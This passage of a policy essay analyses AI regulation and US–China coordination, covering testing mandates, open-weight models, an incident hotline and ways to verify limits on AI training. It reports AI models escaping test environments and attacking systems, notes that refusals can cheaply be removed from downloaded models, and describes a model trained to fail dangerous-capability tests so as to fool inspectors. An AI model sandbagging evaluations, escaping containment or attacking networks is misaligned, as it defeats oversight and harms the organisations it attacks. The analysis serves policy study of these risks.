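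Procurement rules can reach users in government. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and a government could extend such a rule to its contractors. These rules don't affect private individuals or businesses running the model on their own machines. Chip controls can slow development of the next model, as Moonshot expects, but they don't stop people from using the one already released.

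No testing rule can reach the criminal group, because it has no product to keep off the market and no government contract to lose. A cloud company that checks its customers might notice the group if it rents computers, but none of the four levers reaches a copy on the group's own hardware. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. Even above that threshold, a criminal group would be unlikely to file the required paperwork.

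A mandate can affect criminals only before a model is released, through whichever developer publishes the strongest weights. If that developer is American, a law could require it to test the model with the refusals removed and block publication if the results were bad. If the developer is Chinese, those decisions are up to the company and its own government. Mandatory testing therefore addresses the worry about reckless American competitors well, the worry about foreign companies partly, and the worry about criminals hardly at all.

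A level field also wouldn't cover armed forces, because the EU Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

Much of the cost of testing is fixed, so it weighs more on small developers. Suppose a full set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $25 million, as Astral Codex Ten estimated for a large company. That is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, but 5% for one with $500 million, which could be the difference between a profit and a loss. Large companies also have lawyers and contacts in government. It is easy to understand the suspicion that they support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals, since Anthropic has promised substantial financial backing for its own legislative proposal and already does most of what the proposal would require.

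Legislators usually respond by setting a size threshold. California reserves its fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the act, says it focuses on only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules place a burden on large companies that their smaller competitors don't bear, which is the reverse of the complaint.

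But a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. MiniMax spends far less on computing than Anthropic, yet it built M4, which it says escaped from its test environment. A revenue threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would probably also exempt some companies with dangerous models. Regulators could instead require a short, cheap test from every developer above a low threshold, and a full evaluation only for models that do well on the dangerous tasks.

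Publicly funded testing would help more. EquiStamp's experience suggests that a set of 20 unpublished software flaws costs $1 million to $2 million on the open market. If a public agency bought one set and used it to test ten companies' models, it would spend $100,000 to $200,000 per company, and the companies would not have to pay for it. The agency would need to keep the flaws secret and replace them as vendors fixed them. It would also need enough staff to test small companies' models as promptly as OpenAI's, or waiting for tests would become a new burden.

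Open-weight developers have a complaint that is harder to answer. A company that hosts its model can pass a test of its safeguards by adding filters and monitoring accounts, but these no longer apply once someone downloads a model and runs it themselves. If the law requires safeguards that work after release, the developer of a highly capable open-weight model may have no way to comply, while its closed competitors do.

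The EU exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. That balance seems about right. A developer that publishes a weak model does little harm, and a rule that treated it like OpenAI would mainly protect OpenAI from competition. But if a model could help a novice attack a hospital, releasing it openly adds real risk because the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. The developer can't reasonably expect an exemption just because the rule favours its competitors.

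## Agreement between the United States and China

Neither country's laws can make a laboratory in the other wait for test results, so only an agreement between the two governments could slow developers in both. To remove the asymmetry completely, the agreement would have to cover every developer close to the frontier in either country, including those working on military projects or models that are never sold, and slow them all by about the same amount.

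The governments can also agree on less than that.

- They can share incident reports, so that each warns the other when a model escapes or attacks something. This delays nobody.
- They can recognise a common set of tests, which each requires its own developers to run. This evens out the cost of testing, and the release delay too if developers have to wait for the results.
- They can limit the pace of development. This is the only one of the three that would deal with the fear of falling behind while a competitor keeps building.

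In 2026 the United States and China agreed to share warnings, began to talk about tests and promised nothing about pace.

### The September hotline

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Item seven sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same sentences, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The similar wording is a good sign, because governments often publish different accounts of the same meeting.

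Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

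A lot depends on how the agreement defines a reportable incident. When MiniMax's M4 model escaped from a test, it attacked only the company's own systems, so Beijing could reasonably have kept quiet, but American officials would want to know about it. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose models were responsible. California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

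In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could risk war. A similar agreement on AI between the United States and China could name a few specific triggers, such as a model copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control or attacking systems in the other country.

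Crisis communication also depends on both sides answering calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which may help. The AI talks have so far run alongside trade negotiations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported, so a dispute over tariffs could presumably interrupt them.

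The hotline is still worth having because an attack by an escaped model could look like an attack by the government of the country it came from, and a quick message might prevent retaliation. But the hotline doesn't make anyone test a model before an incident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices falls well short of accepting each other's results. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also notes that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development.

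### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. This time the accounts did not match.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from the state news agency Xinhua, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. It reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but presents this as his view, not a joint commitment. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were required but gave no details, Thorbecke reports. He also warned at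 the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Even Bessent's version leaves much open. In one sentence, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and AI should not be autonomous in "major" ones, which are very different promises. An air-defence system that fires within seconds might break the first promise but not the second. The word "involved" is also broad enough to cover an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets a day. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

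In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced the agreement. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but so far the main evidence for it is one American official's television interview.

### What each side would have to see

Unlike a hotline, a limit on the pace of AI development would need inspections, because a country that secretly broke the limit would gain on one that kept to it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

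| What a country has to show | Ways to check it | What else inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips it has, and where | Satellite images, electricity and customs records, visits to data centres and chip factories | Its total computing power and the sites of its military data centres |
| What it trains on them | Records saved by the chips, reruns of parts of the training, monitors on the cables between chips | Training data, methods and the design of the model |
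| How its models did in tests | Joint testing in a sealed facility, cryptographic proofs | What the model can attack, and how to attack the model |

Chips are the natural place to start because a frontier model needs so many of them. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. With their servers and cooling, those chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Such a large power draw is hard to hide, although newer chips do the same work with less power, and a developer could spread them over several sites.

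*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres. Governments can use several of them, including satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers, without the other side's permission. These can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, so inspectors would eventually have to go inside.

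Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or a million. But sampling can't detect chips that aren't on the register. Nvidia's sales records would help complete it, though they will cover a smaller share of China's chips as China makes more of its own. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while they try to make their own chips, and thinks they are "probably many years behind".

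Inspectors who know where a country's chips are still need a way to check what it trains on them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training, a short code that changes if the weights do. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask for the matching record, and rerun a few stretches of the training to confirm that it produces those weights.

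The rerun needs the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. It would have to take place on computers that both sides had inspected and that neither could connect to an outside network. Chinese distrust of American chips is another obstacle. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied having built. A government with that suspicion is unlikely to welcome American chips that report their owners' activity.

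Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest ways round this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and mechanisms that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They count six largely independent approaches, so one could fail without ruining the whole system. But they find that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI next year would have to rely mostly on satellites, inspectors and informants.

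A limit on computing also doesn't stop AI systems from becoming more capable. Researchers keep learning to get more from the same chips, so the two governments would have to lower the limit regularly and negotiate each reduction anew.

Test results are easier to check in one respect, since inspectors need access to a model rather than to a whole country's data centres. A fingerprint of the weights can show that the tested model is the one the developer later uses. Sharing a hacking test is harder, because a good one contains working attacks and its results show which of them succeed. American, Russian and international nuclear specialists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they began to design equipment that would measure the plutonium in a warhead but display only whether it passed. The countries never put it into regular use. A sealed test of an AI model could work the same way,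 with each side supplying secret questions and seeing only a pass or a fail.

Cryptography may eventually remove the need for the sealed room. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a method for proving that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about ten days, and frontier models are far larger. Such a proof also can't show that the model performed as well as it could. A developer could train it to fail questions that test for dangerous abilities, so inspectors would want to try to draw out those abilities themselves, which requires closer access.

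Open-weight models avoid most of this trouble. CAISI didn't need Beijing's help to test DeepSeek's models, and Chinese testers could likewise test any weights an American company publishes. The two governments could start common tests with open-weight models, each checking the other's results on the same downloaded files.

### Would China keep to a limit?

Events in 2026 partly support Bessent's view that "the Chinese won't pause." China agreed to talk and to send warnings, but did not publicly offer to slow down. Its companies are behind and want to catch up, and the American government keeps restricting the chips they need. A Chinese official might reasonably see a promise to slow down as one more restriction.

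The harm from a broken promise depends on how quickly the other side finds out. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries promise to halve their pace, and China secretly continues at full speed. The American lead would shrink to four months after four months and disappear after a year. If both had promised to stop completely, it would disappear in six months. The United States could accept the risk if it could detect cheating within a few months and was ready to return to full speed at once. With a lead of two months, the low end of recent estimates, it would have much less time to notice.

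The risk of cheating is a good argument against a limit on the pace of AI development that nobody can verify, but not against a hotline or common tests, where a country that cheated would gain weeks at most.

Thorbecke bases the case for limited agreement on Beijing's own wish to keep AI under control. Some Chinese statements fit this view. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that no single company, industry or country can deal with AI safety alone. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

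Tang's company is behind the American leaders and would gain if they slowed down, so his remark is weaker evidence than it looks. A government can want full control of its models and also want to have the best ones first. China's interest in control would probably lead it to test for escape and sabotage, and perhaps to share testing methods, but that interest doesn't make it likely to agree to stay behind.

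### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Chinese commentators mostly saw the American calls for a slowdown as a commercial manoeuvre. The state-run newspaper Global Times made this charge in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies want to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added the familiar objection that audits and stricter tests burden later entrants most.

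Global Times also pointed to the companies' actions. Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and the company had committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years. OpenAI endorsed the slowdown within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra. Asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance.

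Some of this criticism is unfair. A company that thinks slowing down on its own is useless will keep buying chips until the others agree to stop. OpenAI also did pause some of its training that summer. The newspaper has its own side to defend, and the companies' motives don't show whether the danger is real.

But the complaint about terms is serious. Amodei wants limits on the pace of Chinese development, continued chip controls, and stronger measures against distillation, so China would accept a slower pace without getting any of the chips it lacks. The form of the limit matters too. Suppose the best American model scores 170 on Epoch's index, the best Chinese model scores 163, and both countries normally gain 14 points a year.

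| Agreement | American lead after one year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 points, or six months at the normal pace | Neither |
| Both countries halve their pace | 7 points, which now take a year to close | The United States |
| Neither may go above 177 | None, because both have reached the ceiling | China |

An equal slowdown therefore favors the leader by prolonging its lead, while a ceiling lets the follower catch up. A slowly rising ceiling, or a slowdown combined with looser chip controls, would fall between the two, and a real negotiation would probably be about where between them to settle. American companies could answer the charge of self-interest by saying which of these arrangements they would accept. So far, most public calls have been for arrangements that preserve the American lead.

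### Criminals and downloaded models

Agreements between governments don't bind criminal groups. American and Chinese officials discussed a protocol in May to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but the September list doesn't include one. The closest thing to one is a remark by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

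The same list's item on drugs is a better precedent. Police in the two countries had worked together on cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. Similar cooperation against people who use AI to break into networks would do more against criminals than any limit on training. It would also be harder to arrange, because each government suspects the other of being behind some of the hacking. Bessent complained about cyberattacks with "dangerous" Chinese models on the same day he described the Shenzhen understanding.

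No agreement can control models that people have already downloaded, because neither government can recall the copies. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to figures that Global Times cites, and users have made more than 113,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

The two governments could still agree on which model weights their companies may publish in future. This would be a large concession for China, whose companies win users abroad by offering free models. A developer in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could also fill part of the gap.
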